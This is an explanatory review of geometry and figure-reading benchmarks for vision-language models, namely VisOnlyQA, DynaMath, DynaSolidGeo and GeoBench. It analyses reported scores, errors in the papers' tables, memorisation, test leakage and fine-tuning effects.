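The weakest models score close to this. Phi-3.5-vision, a small model from Microsoft, scored 35.6% on the existing figures, and LLaVA-Next 8B scored 33.3%. If the wording gave away many answers, even models that can't read the figures should do better than that. LLaVA-Next 8B also scored exactly 50% on the triangle and quadrilateral questions in both sets, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time.

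### Do the items test only reading?

Kamoi and colleagues checked this by asking models to explain their answers and sorting the errors in 250 explanations by hand. Almost all the errors were misreadings of the figure. For weaker models, up to 10% of the mistakes may have had another cause, so a small difference in score between two weak models is little evidence of which one reads figures better.

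Having the models write out an explanation also didn't help consistently, although it helps a lot on problems that need reasoning. On the existing figures, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and InternVL2-76B, an open model, lost 1.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.2 points, mostly on the chemistry and chart questions. Its score on each of the six geometry tasks changed by five points or less, and sometimes fell. These 2024 models evidently could not use reasoning to make up for misreading a figure.

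### Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two sets

The revised paper covers 23 models and reports that the best, a May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.0% on existing figures and 55.4% on generated ones. Most of this gap disappears on closer inspection, so it is weak evidence that generated figures are much harder or that models have memorized exam figures.

The 79.0% average printed for Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to be a mistake. For other models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, the printed average equals the share of correct answers over all 900 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro's task scores add up to 626 correct answers, which is 69.6%. The printed average for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 49.2%, also doesn't match its current task scores, which give 46.3%. The 49.2% comes from the first version of the benchmark.

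The headings in the paper's table for existing figures are also out of order. They list diameter, length, angle and area, but the columns contain length, angle, area and diameter. The row for random guessing shows this, because it has 20% under "diameter" and 50% under "area", whereas guessing scores 20% on area in the table for generated figures. The fine-tuning table also gives InternVL2-8B 29% for length on existing figures before training, and the main table has the same 29% under "diameter". Going by the headings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on area questions about existing figures and 48% on generated ones, but the 90% is its score on the diameter task, which the generated set doesn't include.

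With the columns in the right order, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro are:

| Task | Random guessing | Existing figures | Generated figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 50% | 66% | 68% |
| Quadrilateral | 50% | 52% | 67% |
| Length | 20% | 55% | 61% |
| Angle | 20% | 59% | 47% |
| Area | 20% | 56% | 48% |
| **Average of these five** | **32%** | **57.6%** | **58.2%** |
| Diameter | 50% | 90% | not included |
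| Chemistry, true or false | 50% | 92% | not included |
| Chemistry, select all | 6% | 88% | not included |
| Charts, reading values | 20% | 86% | not included |
| Charts, intersections | 50% | 72% | not included |
| 3D, size | 33% | not included | 74% |
| 3D, angle | 20% | not included | 23% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages on the existing and generated sets differ by 0.6 points on the five tasks the sets share. Each average covers 500 items and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The printed gap is 23.6 points, of which 9.4 come from using the wrong average and the rest from comparing different tasks. The existing set includes chemistry and chart questions, which the model answers well. The generated set includes questions about angles between 3D objects, on which it barely beats guessing.

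The individual tasks vary more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15 points higher on generated quadrilaterals and 12 points lower on generated angles. With 100 items per task, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points, so 15 points is a little over two standard errors. A difference that large is not very surprising among five comparisons, so we can't tell from the table whether generated quadrilaterals really are easier to read.

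The other models also score about the same on both sets of shared tasks. GPT-4o averages 41.0% on existing figures and 38.0% on generated ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 45.2% and 41.2%, Claude Opus 4 38.6% and 36.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 37.0% and 41.2%. The agreement is weak evidence for these models because they all score close to the 32% that guessing would give, and a model that mostly guesses scores about the same on any set of figures. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scores far enough above guessing for the agreement to be informative.

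The *VisOnlyQA* project website gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 59.9% on generated figures, but the five geometry scores in that row are identical to those for existing figures, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The scores in the table above come from the paper.

### Busier figures

The two sets agree even though the generated figures are more crowded, with an average of 10.6 lines and 9.3 labelled points, compared with 5.8 and 5.0 in the existing figures. The averages for existing figures come from a hand count of only 24 diagrams, but the difference is large.

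To test whether extra lines make a figure harder to read, Kamoi and colleagues generated simple figures with two to six lines, 50 for each number of lines and each task, and gave them to InternVL2-76B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models did badly throughout, even with only two or three lines. It also made little difference whether the two segments to be compared were parallel or at an angle to each other, although the team had expected parallel segments to be easier. The paper concludes that the models have a more basic problem than crowded figures. That seems right for these two models, but they were so close to guessing that extra lines could hardly have lowered their scores, so testing whether clutter matters requires a model that can read the simple figures.

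Existing figures also have their own difficulties, which might offset their simplicity. For example, the first triangle item in the released set is only 103 by 165 pixels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-equal averages could therefore come from two different kinds of difficulty that happen to balance out.

### Fine-tuning on generated figures

Kamoi and colleagues suspected that models read figures badly because their training data contains too few examples that require careful looking. They fine-tuned six open models on the generated training set, training a separate copy of each model on each task's 10,000 items. They then tested the copies on generated figures and on existing figures, which are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different range of items than the training data.

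This table gives the average over the five shared tasks, computed from the paper's task scores. Guessing would score 32%.

| Model | Generated, before | Generated, after | Existing, before | Existing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 33.4% | 38.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 34.8% | 52.4% | 29.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.2% | 66.2% | 35.2% | 48.2% |
| InternVL2-4B | 32.8% | 56.2% | 34.2% | 46.0% |
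| InternVL2-8B | 33.8% | 66.4% | 33.2% | 52.4% |
| InternVL2-26B | 35.6% | 63.0% | 32.6% | 55.0% |

Phi-3.5-vision hardly improved. The other models gained 18 to 33 points on generated figures and 12 to 22 points on existing figures, which people had drawn for exams and textbooks. About three fifths of the improvement therefore carried over to the existing figures, so the models had learned something about reading figures in general as well as something about the engine's own figures.

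Fine-tuning also made scores on the two sets diverge. InternVL2-8B scored about the same on both before fine-tuning and 14 points higher on generated figures afterwards. It then beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on generated figures (66.4% against 58.2%) but still trailed it on existing figures (52.4% against 57.6%). Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-26B show the same reversal. A score on generated figures may therefore be a fair guide to other figures only if the model has not trained on the engine's output.

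How much of the improvement carried over from generated to existing figures depended on the task. Length questions improved the most, with InternVL2-8B going from 21% to 78% on generated figures and from 29% to 70% on existing ones. On area, it rose from 23% to 66% on generated figures but only from 27% to 45% on existing ones. Angle questions improved much less. After 10,000 training examples, its score on them had risen from 17% to 36% on generated figures but fallen from 30% to 26% on existing ones.

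The 3D tasks show the same contrast. All six models learned to compare the sizes of 3D objects, five of them perfectly. None learned to judge the angles between 3D objects. After training they still scored between 20% and 28% on that task, compared with 20% for guessing and 95% for people. Lack of examples can explain the failures on length and size, but seems to explain only a small part of the failures on angles. InternVL2-26B also ended up no better than the smaller InternVL2-8B on generated figures.

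### Where the reading fails

A model might misjudge a length because its vision encoder loses the information or because its language model fails to use it. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on InternVL2-8B by training only one part at a time:

| Part trained | Length, generated | Length, existing | Area, generated | Area, existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 29% | 23% | 27% |
| Vision encoder | 62% | 47% | 46% | 29% |
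| Language model | 78% | 70% | 66% | 45% |
| Everything | 83% | 71% | 68% | 42% |

Training only the language model worked nearly as well as training the whole model. The encoder was unchanged in that case, so its output must already have contained most of the length information needed, which the language model had not learned to use.

A comparison of InternVL2-4B and InternVL2-8B, which share an encoder but have language models of different sizes, supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, the larger model does better on both sets. The comparison before fine-tuning is less clear because the reported scores on existing figures, 38.4% and 40.7%, are averages over all ten tasks, while the scores after fine-tuning cover only five. On those five tasks, both models were at the level of guessing before fine-tuning, so those scores can't show which was better.

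### Training on MathGLANCE-style figures

Sun and colleagues also found that training on generated figures can improve a model's reading of diagrams, but only with the right kind of description. They trained a small maths model on 200,000 image-text pairs from their engine, in which the text lists each figure's shapes, their positions and their relations. The model's score on MathGLANCE rose, most of all on locating shapes. Training it on captions from two other generated datasets, AutoGeo and MAVIS, made it worse.

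The better reading also helped with problem solving. After further training on the same reasoning problems, the model scored 28.1% on MathVista, about 4 points more than the versions trained on the other captions. That is still less than half of what the crowd workers on MathVista scored, so better reading removed only a small part of the difficulty.

### Later work and the age of the scores

There appear to be no published VisOnlyQA scores for models released in 2026, so the results above, which cover models up to May 2025, are probably out of date. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests weak points in models that process images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 21 to 31 points higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in its three broad categories of results. These categories aren't geometry tasks, so the improvement on VisOnlyQA could be larger or smaller.

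Newer benchmarks also test reading separately. *Enhancing Geometric Perception in VLMs via Translator-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GeoPerceive, which tests whether models can recognise the points, lines and circles in a generated diagram. One engine samples a short program that lists these elements and any constraints on them, and a second draws the diagram from it. *NoReGeo* (2026) poses elementary problems in text alone, with a picture of the points, and with a picture of the points and the lines between them. A model that solves the text version but fails with a picture probably knows the geometry but can't read the figure. None of the more than 45 models tested reached the human level.

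VisOnlyQA is available in two versions, the original on Hugging Face and an adaptation for VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing VLMs. Kamoi and colleagues ask users to state which one they used, because the adaptation has different prompts and leaves out the chemistry task in which guessing scores only 6%. Without that task, the guessing score on the existing figures rises from 34.2% to 35.9%.

Contamination is also a concern because the test items are fixed, public files, and the 70,000 training items come from the same engine as the generated test. The existing figures may be in a model's training data, but the questions about them are new, so having seen a figure would not reveal the answer. An evaluator can use the public scripts to make fresh figures for the generated set, but a model trained on the engine's output could still have an advantage. Such training added more than 30 points for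 some of the fine-tuned models.

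## DynaMath and DynaSolidGeo: new variants of the same question

A team that builds a generated benchmark can publish a fixed set of questions, the program that generates them, or both. A fixed set lets everyone compare scores on the same questions, but it can leak. With the program, each evaluator can generate a new test set.

DynaMath and DynaSolidGeo start from questions that people wrote, whereas GeomVerse and VisOnlyQA's engine compose figures from scratch. Each question is turned into a program, called a seed question, whose numbers, labels or figure change from run to run. (The seed is the number that fixes the program's random choices.) Each run produces a variant, and several variants of one question show whether a model that solves it once can solve it again with different numbers.

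### DynaMath

In *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) turned 501 maths questions with pictures into Python programs. They took 227 of the questions from existing datasets, including 107 from MathVista, and collected or wrote the other 274. Only 77 are about plane geometry and 15 about solid geometry. The largest topics are statistics and analytic geometry, which mostly covers graphs of functions.

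Each program samples the conditions of the question and computes the answer. Of these programs, 470 also draw a new picture, while the other 31 keep one picture and change only the text. About 17% of the seed questions have more than a million possible variants, but about 7% have ten or fewer, so a model could memorise every variant of those questions.

The team generated ten variants of every seed question, 5,010 items in all, and tested 14 models on them. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

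### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

With N seed questions and M variants of each, Zou and colleagues compute two scores:

average-case accuracy = correct answers / (N × M)

worst-case accuracy = seed questions with all M variants correct / N

If a model gets each variant right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, its average-case accuracy is 80%, but it gets all ten variants of a question right only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, so its worst-case accuracy is about 11%. A model that gets every variant right for 80% of the questions and every variant wrong for the rest scores 80% on both measures. Worst-case accuracy therefore distinguishes two models that would get the same score on an ordinary test.

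Worst-case accuracy also depends on the number of variants. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each variant correctly, independently of the others, it gets every variant right for 86% of questions with three variants and 60% of questions with ten. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of variants.

These are the 2024 results for some of the models:

| Solver | All topics, average | All topics, worst | Plane geometry, average | Plane geometry, worst |
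|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 49.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 56.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 52.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 48.1% | 27.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| People | 77.3% | not measured | 79.9% | not measured |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all ten variants right for 177 of the 501 seed questions, a worst-case accuracy of 35.3%. It got about 46% of the variants right for the other 324 questions. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since about a third of the seed questions are multiple choice. With the same average accuracy of 64.8%, worst-case accuracy would be about 1% if the model had an independent 64.8% chance on every variant, and 64.8% if it always got either all or none of a question's variants right.

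GPT-4o got all ten variants right for 29 of the 77 seed questions on plane geometry, compared with 17 for Claude. With so few questions, each of these worst-case scores has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The human scores come from 20 students, who together saw two variants of each question. People make mistakes too, but nobody measured how often a person gets all ten variants right, so the worst-case scores have no human baseline.

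The undergraduate column of the published average-case table is wrong. The table gives GPT-4o 68.6% on elementary-school questions, 61.8% on high-school questions and 36.8% on undergraduate questions, but its overall score of 63.7% is possible only if the undergraduate score is about 65%. The undergraduate scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the same problem. Zou and colleagues conclude that models' accuracy falls as the question level rises, but the corrected scores for these three models show no steady fall.

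### Are the models recalling answers?

A low worst-case score could come from random errors, so DynaMath had four models answer the same questions five times. Between 92.5% and 99.0% of the answers matched the first one. High agreement is expected at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make answers repeatable, but the result does show that the models' failures on particular variants are stable. For 21.8% of the seed questions, GPT-4o could solve some variants but failed others every time.

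One such question shows the graph of |x − a|, a V shape with its corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. The answer is "no" only if a = 0. GPT-4o kept placing the corner at 0 even when the graph showed it somewhere else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly gave the period of sine curves as 2π whatever the picture showed.

Zou and colleagues call this memorisation. They found it in seven (4.1%) of the 171 questions that Claude got wrong. Even in those seven, the model may not be recalling a test item, since 2π is the period of the standard sine function and the period textbooks show most often. Recalled answers therefore explain little of the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy. A prompt telling the models to rely on the image and not on memory raised GPT-4o's worst-case score only from 34.7% to 36.1%.

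The team sorted 169 wrong answers from Claude by type of error, and the results point to more ordinary causes. A third of the answers came from misreading the figure, 27% from reasoning errors, 19% from calculation errors and 18% from invented details. In one geometry question, a parallelogram has a base of 19 feet and a slanted side of 8 feet that leans over by 3 feet. Claude multiplied 19 by 8, but the height is √(8² − 3²) ≈ 7.416 feet, so the area is about 140.9 square feet. A textbook author would probably have chosen a slanted side of 5 feet, which makes the height exactly 4. Random numbers rarely work out that neatly, and the team blames them for many of the calculation errors.

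### The same gap in 2026

These models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization* (2026), for example, includes it among its tests. Newer evidence on consistency comes from a different benchmark.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People wrote the questions, which come in families of four close variants and are not about geometry diagrams. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*,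 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

The drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being correct, then even with only two tries at each of four variants, all eight answers would be correct 0.97⁸ ≈ 78% of the time. The models' errors must therefore cluster in certain families, as Claude's did in DynaMath.

Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to be hard, keeping a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. They do show that even models with nearly perfect scores on single answers do worse when they must answer consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with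 text.

### DynaSolidGeo and a cube in three versions

In *DynaSolidGeo*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to solid geometry, which makes up only 3% of DynaMath. They collected 503 problems from China's university entrance exam, American maths competitions and training books. Experts worked with language models to turn each problem into a Python program that writes the question and computes the answer, and a MATLAB program that draws the solid.

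One seed question is about a cube ABCD-A₁B₁C₁D₁ with edge length a. It asks for the shortest distance between a point on the circle inscribed in the face ABCD and a point on the circle through A, B, C₁ and D₁. Every point of the inscribed circle is a√2/2 from the centre of the cube, and every point of the other circle is a√3/2 from it. The two points are closest when they lie on one ray from the centre, so the answer is

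a(√3 − √2)/2 ≈ 0.159a.

For each variant, the program picks

- a scaling factor between 0.1 and 100, which sets the edge length,
- ten random capital letters to name the points, and
- two camera angles, from which MATLAB draws the cube.

In the published examples, seeds 0, 1 and 2 give scaling factors of 84.5, 13.5 and 95.6, so the correct answers for the three cubes are about 13.43, 2.15 and 15.19. Responses within 1% of these values count as correct.

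The method is the same in all three, so a model that has memorised the formula from a competition book only needs to insert the new edge length. It doesn't need the picture, because the text describes the whole figure and the program always draws a cube of side 1. The published program also places the inscribed circle on the opposite face from the one in the question. The cube's symmetry keeps the answer the same, but a model that relied on the picture would use a different circle.

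For some seed questions, the answer is the same in every variant. One asks for the ratio of a cylinder's surface area to that of its inscribed sphere, which is 3 to 2 at any size. Rescaling also leaves angles unchanged. A model that has memorised the answer to such a question can therefore answer new variants correctly.

### From the original questions to the variants

DynaSolidGeo generated three versions of each seed question, using random seeds 0, 1 and 2, for a total of 1,509 items. GPT-5 scored highest with 70.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 32.7%. Claude probably did much less reasoning than GPT-5, since its answers averaged about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and GPT-5's averaged 8,500.

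Wu and colleagues also tested the models on the original questions, and all of them scored higher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20.4 points and InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, by 17.6. They interpret the gap as a sign that the models had seen the originals and were partly relying on memory. This is plausible, since the originals are public exam problems, but the variants also differ in three ways that each make a problem harder even for a model that has never seen the original. Their edges have lengths such as 169.0, their angles appear as 0.5235987755982988 instead of 30°, and random letters replace the usual A, B, C and D.

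At least one seed question also produces impossible variants. With seed 0, it describes a cylinder with base radius 169 and surface area 5,309.29, but the two circular ends alone would have an area of 2π × 169² ≈ 179,000. The program seems to have multiplied a radius of 2 and an area of 20π by the same factor of 84.5, although areas grow with the square of the scale. Seed 2 produces the same fault. The question is one of 16 that the paper prints as examples, too few to estimate how common such faults are, but each such fault lowers the score on the variants and not on the originals.

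If the drop in accuracy comes from models recalling answers, it should be small on seed questions with constant answers and much larger on those whose answers change. The paper does not report the drop separately for these two groups.

A second score counts an answer only if the reasoning is sound. A text-only model, Qwen3-14B, compares each solution with a reference written by experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 62.0% to 52.6%, while the Qwen3-VL models lose less than a point each. The Qwen3-VL models may reason more carefully, but the judge is also a Qwen3 model and may score their style of writing higher.

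### Three kinds of leakage

Fresh variants protect against only some of the ways in which a benchmark can end up in training data.

**Item leakage** is the ordinary kind of contamination, in which finished test items appear in a model's training data. Generating new variants for each evaluation prevents it, provided the seed question has enough variants and their answers differ.

**Template leakage** means the model has seen the sentence pattern or the underlying problem, often with a worked solution. Both benchmarks are exposed to it because their seed questions mostly come from public sources. Changing the numbers does not remove the advantage if the model already knows the formula. Whether this should count against the model is debatable, since much of school geometry consists of applying a known method to new numbers. But a score earned this way is weak evidence of how the model would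 do on problems with an unfamiliar structure.

**Engine leakage** occurs when a developer trains a model on the program's output, as Sharma and colleagues did openly with GeomVerse's training problems. Publishing the program makes this easier because developers can use it to generate unlimited training data with correct answers.

Zou and colleagues tried to measure the effect of template leakage without training a model. They put three solved variants of a question in the prompt and asked for the answer to a fourth. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 65.3% for GPT-4o and from 53.7% to 57.4% for Qwen2-VL-72B. When the prompt contained the tested question itself with its answer, the two models reached only 73.1% and 77.0%. Because the models did not reliably use an answer they were given, the experiment probably understates the effect of training on variants.

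Training has larger effects. Wu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3-VL models on about 3,600 of their own variants and tested them on seed questions that were not in the training set. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17.0% to 26.0%. Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the 4,096-token limit on answers in the training runs. The same model scored 41.9% in the main test, where its answers averaged almost 14,000 tokens.

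In a clearer case from outside geometry, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, built an engine that generates text problems about arguments and counterarguments, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its output. The share of new problems the model solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, on a test that included engine settings it had never trained on. The model improved on only some of thirteen other benchmarks. None of the test items had leaked, so a fresh test set would not have revealed that the model had practised on the engine.

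### What a fresh test set costs

Two laboratories that each generate their own items are no longer giving the same test. DynaSolidGeo shows how much this can matter, because the paper reports the accuracy for each seed:

| Model | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 63.4% | 66.0% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 60.2% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
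| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46.3% | 39.8% | 39.6% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.0% | 30.4% | 33.6% | 32.7% |

The larger Qwen model beats Gemini by 5.8 points on seed 1 and loses by 3.4 on seed 2. A team that ran only one of these seeds could have reported either model as the better one. (Not every row in the paper is reliable. The seed 0 scores of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct repeat its three-seed averages, and the three scores of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking average 55.7%, not the 58.2% in the main table.)

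Some of this variation is ordinary sampling error, but variants of one question can also differ in difficulty. The published examples of counting problems use the same words for every seed, "Please count how many rectangular prisms are in the figure", and only the camera moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 16 of the 35 counting problems with seed 0, 11 with seed 1 and 5 with seed 2. Some angles probably hide edges that others show, and the cube program in the paper can pick any angle, including views from almost directly above or below.

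DynaMath's 5,010 items come from only 501 seed questions, with ten variants each. An average-case score near 65% therefore has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if a model's results on the ten variants of a question are independent, and 2.1 points if the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Generating more variants per question would reduce the first figure but not the second, which falls only with more seed questions.

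To make scores comparable, evaluators need to test all the models on the same seeds and publish those seeds so that others can recreate and check the items. But once the seeds are public, anyone with the program can generate the same items and train on them. DynaSolidGeo's seeds 0, 1 and 2 are now effectively a fixed test set, and they are also the seeds that people trying out the program are likely to use first. The safest order is to choose new seeds after the developers have finished training the models, run the test, and then publish the seeds.

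Deveci and colleagues provide both kinds of test, a frozen set of 1,440 problems for comparing models and a generator that makes new problems. Evaluators can compare scores on the two to check for item leakage. If a model does much better on the frozen set than on new problems of the same kinds and difficulty, it has probably seen the frozen ones. This check cannot detect engine leakage, which raises both scores.

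## GeoBench: testing the steps of a solution as well as the answer

The benchmarks described so far mostly grade the final answer. DynaSolidGeo also grades the reasoning, but it relies on a language model to judge it. Grading the steps matters because a bad derivation can still reach the right answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) sampled 16 solutions per problem from a small language model that received each figure as text. They took 195 problems where at least one sample had the right number and gave one such solution for each to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, without revealing whether the answer was right. GPT-5.4 accepted the derivation in 12 cases and rejected it in 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. A stronger solver would probably do better, because the problems were hard for the small model and 16 attempts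 gave it many chances to reach the right number by luck.

Feng and colleagues released GeoBench in December 2025. It tests the steps of a solution directly with 1,021 multiple-choice questions. An engine called TrustGeoGen generates every problem with a full derivation, so a program can compute the answer to a question about a step just as it can compute a length.

### How TrustGeoGen builds a reasoning graph

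GeomVerse works backwards from the answer. TrustGeoGen, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TrustGeoGen*, first works forwards from the figure:

1. The engine picks a base scene, which is a simple figure such as a triangle or a circle with a few measurements. The facts that define it are the first premises.
2. It adds constructions, such as a midpoint or a tangent. Each one must attach to the existing figure and brings new premises. A compiler then checks that all the conditions can hold together. For GeoBench this is *Newclid* (2024), an expanded version of AlphaGeometry.
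3. It applies deduction rules to the premises, adds every statement that follows, and applies the rules again until nothing new appears.
4. It picks one of the derived statements as the goal and traces it back to the premises.

The third step produces a reasoning graph, which records every statement along with the rule and the earlier statements that led to it. GeoBench uses 40 base scenes, 76 constructions and 42 rules.

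Take a triangle ABC with these premises: O is the midpoint of AB, OC = OA, M is the midpoint of AC, AB = 10 and AC = 6. The rules give, among other things:

- Angle ACB = 90°, because C lies on the circle with diameter AB.
- OM ∥ BC, because O and M are the midpoints of two sides.
- OM ⊥ AC, from the right angle and the parallel lines.
- BC = 8, from the right angle and the two lengths.
- AM = 3, because M is the midpoint of AC.

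Suppose the engine picks OM ⊥ AC as the goal. It derived that statement from the right angle and the parallel lines. It derived the right angle from the first two premises, and the parallel lines from the two midpoints. The solution therefore has three steps and uses three premises. It does not use the lengths BC = 8 and AM = 3.

Fu and colleagues generated 200,000 problems in two days on one 60-core processor. They kept only problems whose solution had at least five steps and used at least half of the premises, so this example would be too short.

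### Six questions from one graph

Each GeoBench item has one right option and three wrong ones, and the program takes nearly all of them from the graph:

- Numerical perception (168 items) asks which measurement the figure shows. The right option is a numerical premise, such as AB = 10. The program makes wrong options by changing the number (AB = 7) or naming a point that isn't in the figure (AY = 9).
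- Structural perception (135 items) asks which relationship the figure shows. The right option is a premise such as "O is the midpoint of AB". The wrong ones are negations of other premises, such as "M is not the midpoint of AC".
- Irrelevant premise filtering (200 items) asks which premise the goal doesn't need. The right option is any premise outside the traced solution, here AB = 10 or AC = 6, and the wrong ones are three premises inside it.
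- Sub-goal decomposition (200 items) asks what must hold just before the last step. The right option here is "angle ACB = 90° and OM ∥ BC". A wrong option contains some of these statements, or none, mixed with other derived statements, as in "angle ACB = 90° and BC = 8".
- Theorem selection (171 items) asks which rule the solution did not use. The right option is a random rule from outside the solution, and the wrong ones are three rules from inside it.
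- Faulty branch localization (147 items) shows a series of steps that shares its beginning with the solution but ends somewhere else, and asks for the first step that went wrong. If the series derives the right angle and then BC = 8, the right option is the step to BC = 8. The wrong options are three other steps in the series.

### Scores by task

The newest large commercial model tested is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. There appear to be no published GeoBench scores for models released in 2026.

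| Solver | Numerical perception | Structural perception | Irrelevant premise | Sub-goals | Theorem selection | Faulty branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.6% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 56.7% | 52.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.0% | 74.8% | 70.0% | 91.0% | 54.4% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 75.0% | 65.2% | 61.5% | 77.0% | 53.2% | 27.9% |
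| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 60.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 45.0% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.5% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 45.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 23.0% | 44.0% | 57.5% | 35.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 77.0% | 47.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.5% | 18.5% | 32.0% | 41.0% | 37.1% | 25.2% |

Five experts with doctorates each answered a fifth of the items. The team dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other three, so each human score is based on only about 80 to 120 answers.

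Feng and colleagues sort the tasks into four levels, inspired by the van Hiele model of how people's geometric thinking develops. They conclude that scores generally fall as the level rises, but the table only partly supports this. o3 did better on sub-goal decomposition, a second-level task, than on either of the first-level perception tasks. Several models scored no better than chance on one of those perception tasks, structural perception. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read printed measurements as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and better than o3, but it could not identify relationships such as three points lying on one line.

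The scores are fairly stable. Repeating the runs for five models changed most scores by less than five points, and rotating the figures by up to 20° changed the Qwen models' scores by at most about eight points.

### Step scores and final answers

Feng and colleagues compared the task scores with accuracy on final answers to find out which tasks matter for solving whole problems. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

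| Final answers on | Numerical perception | Structural perception | Irrelevant premise | Sub-goals | Theorem selection | Faulty branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustGeoGen problems | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GeoQA | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Geometry3K | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

GeoBench concludes that filtering premises and finding sub-goals strongly influence problem solving, but the correlations can't show influence. They cover only 12 or 13 models, and the larger and newer ones do better at almost everything, so any task on which these models score higher will correlate with final-answer accuracy. The low correlations for faulty branch localization are equally uninformative, because every model scored close to chance on it.

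The first row is also in some doubt. It supposedly covers the 285 GeoBench problems with numerical answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 49.58% is impossible with 285 problems. All the scores fit a set of 240, the size of the test set that Fu and colleagues built with the same engine.

The GeoQA row is more useful, since people wrote those problems. A model's rank on GeoBench's planning tasks was a good predictor of its rank on these middle-school exam problems. The best GeoQA score was o3's 83.3%, below the 92.3% scored by the students in Chen and colleagues' study. These results therefore don't support the GeoBench paper's remark that some models have surpassed people on GeoQA. The comparison is rough, because the models probably had no answer options to choose from.

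Training carries over less reliably. Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on TrustGeoGen problems alone lowered its GeoQA score from 37.0% to 28.4%. Training on GeoQA's own problems raised it to 39.7%, and training on both raised it to 43.5%. One reason may be that the figures look different. When Feng and colleagues plotted images from both benchmarks by similarity, the two sets formed largely separate groups. They take the wider spread of their own figures as a sign of variety, but *GeoSym127K* (2026), which presents a competing engine, calls TrustGeoGen's diagrams unnatural.

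### What the options give away

Feng and colleagues ran four Qwen models without the images. On numerical perception, the models still scored 33.9%, 39.3%, 47.6% and 51.2%, with a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, compared with 24.6% for guessing. The paper's example of this task does not describe the figure in its text, so the models probably beat guessing by using the answer options.

One question has the options AB = 1, AB = 6, AB = 2 and BM = 1. Wrong options are made by changing the number or the label, so a solver can guess that the true premise is about AB, which leaves three choices. If two options name unfamiliar points, only two choices remain. Guessing among the remaining choices would give 33% to 50% accuracy, close to what the models scored without images. Adding the images raised scores by 20 to 48 points, so most of a good score on this task comes from the figure.

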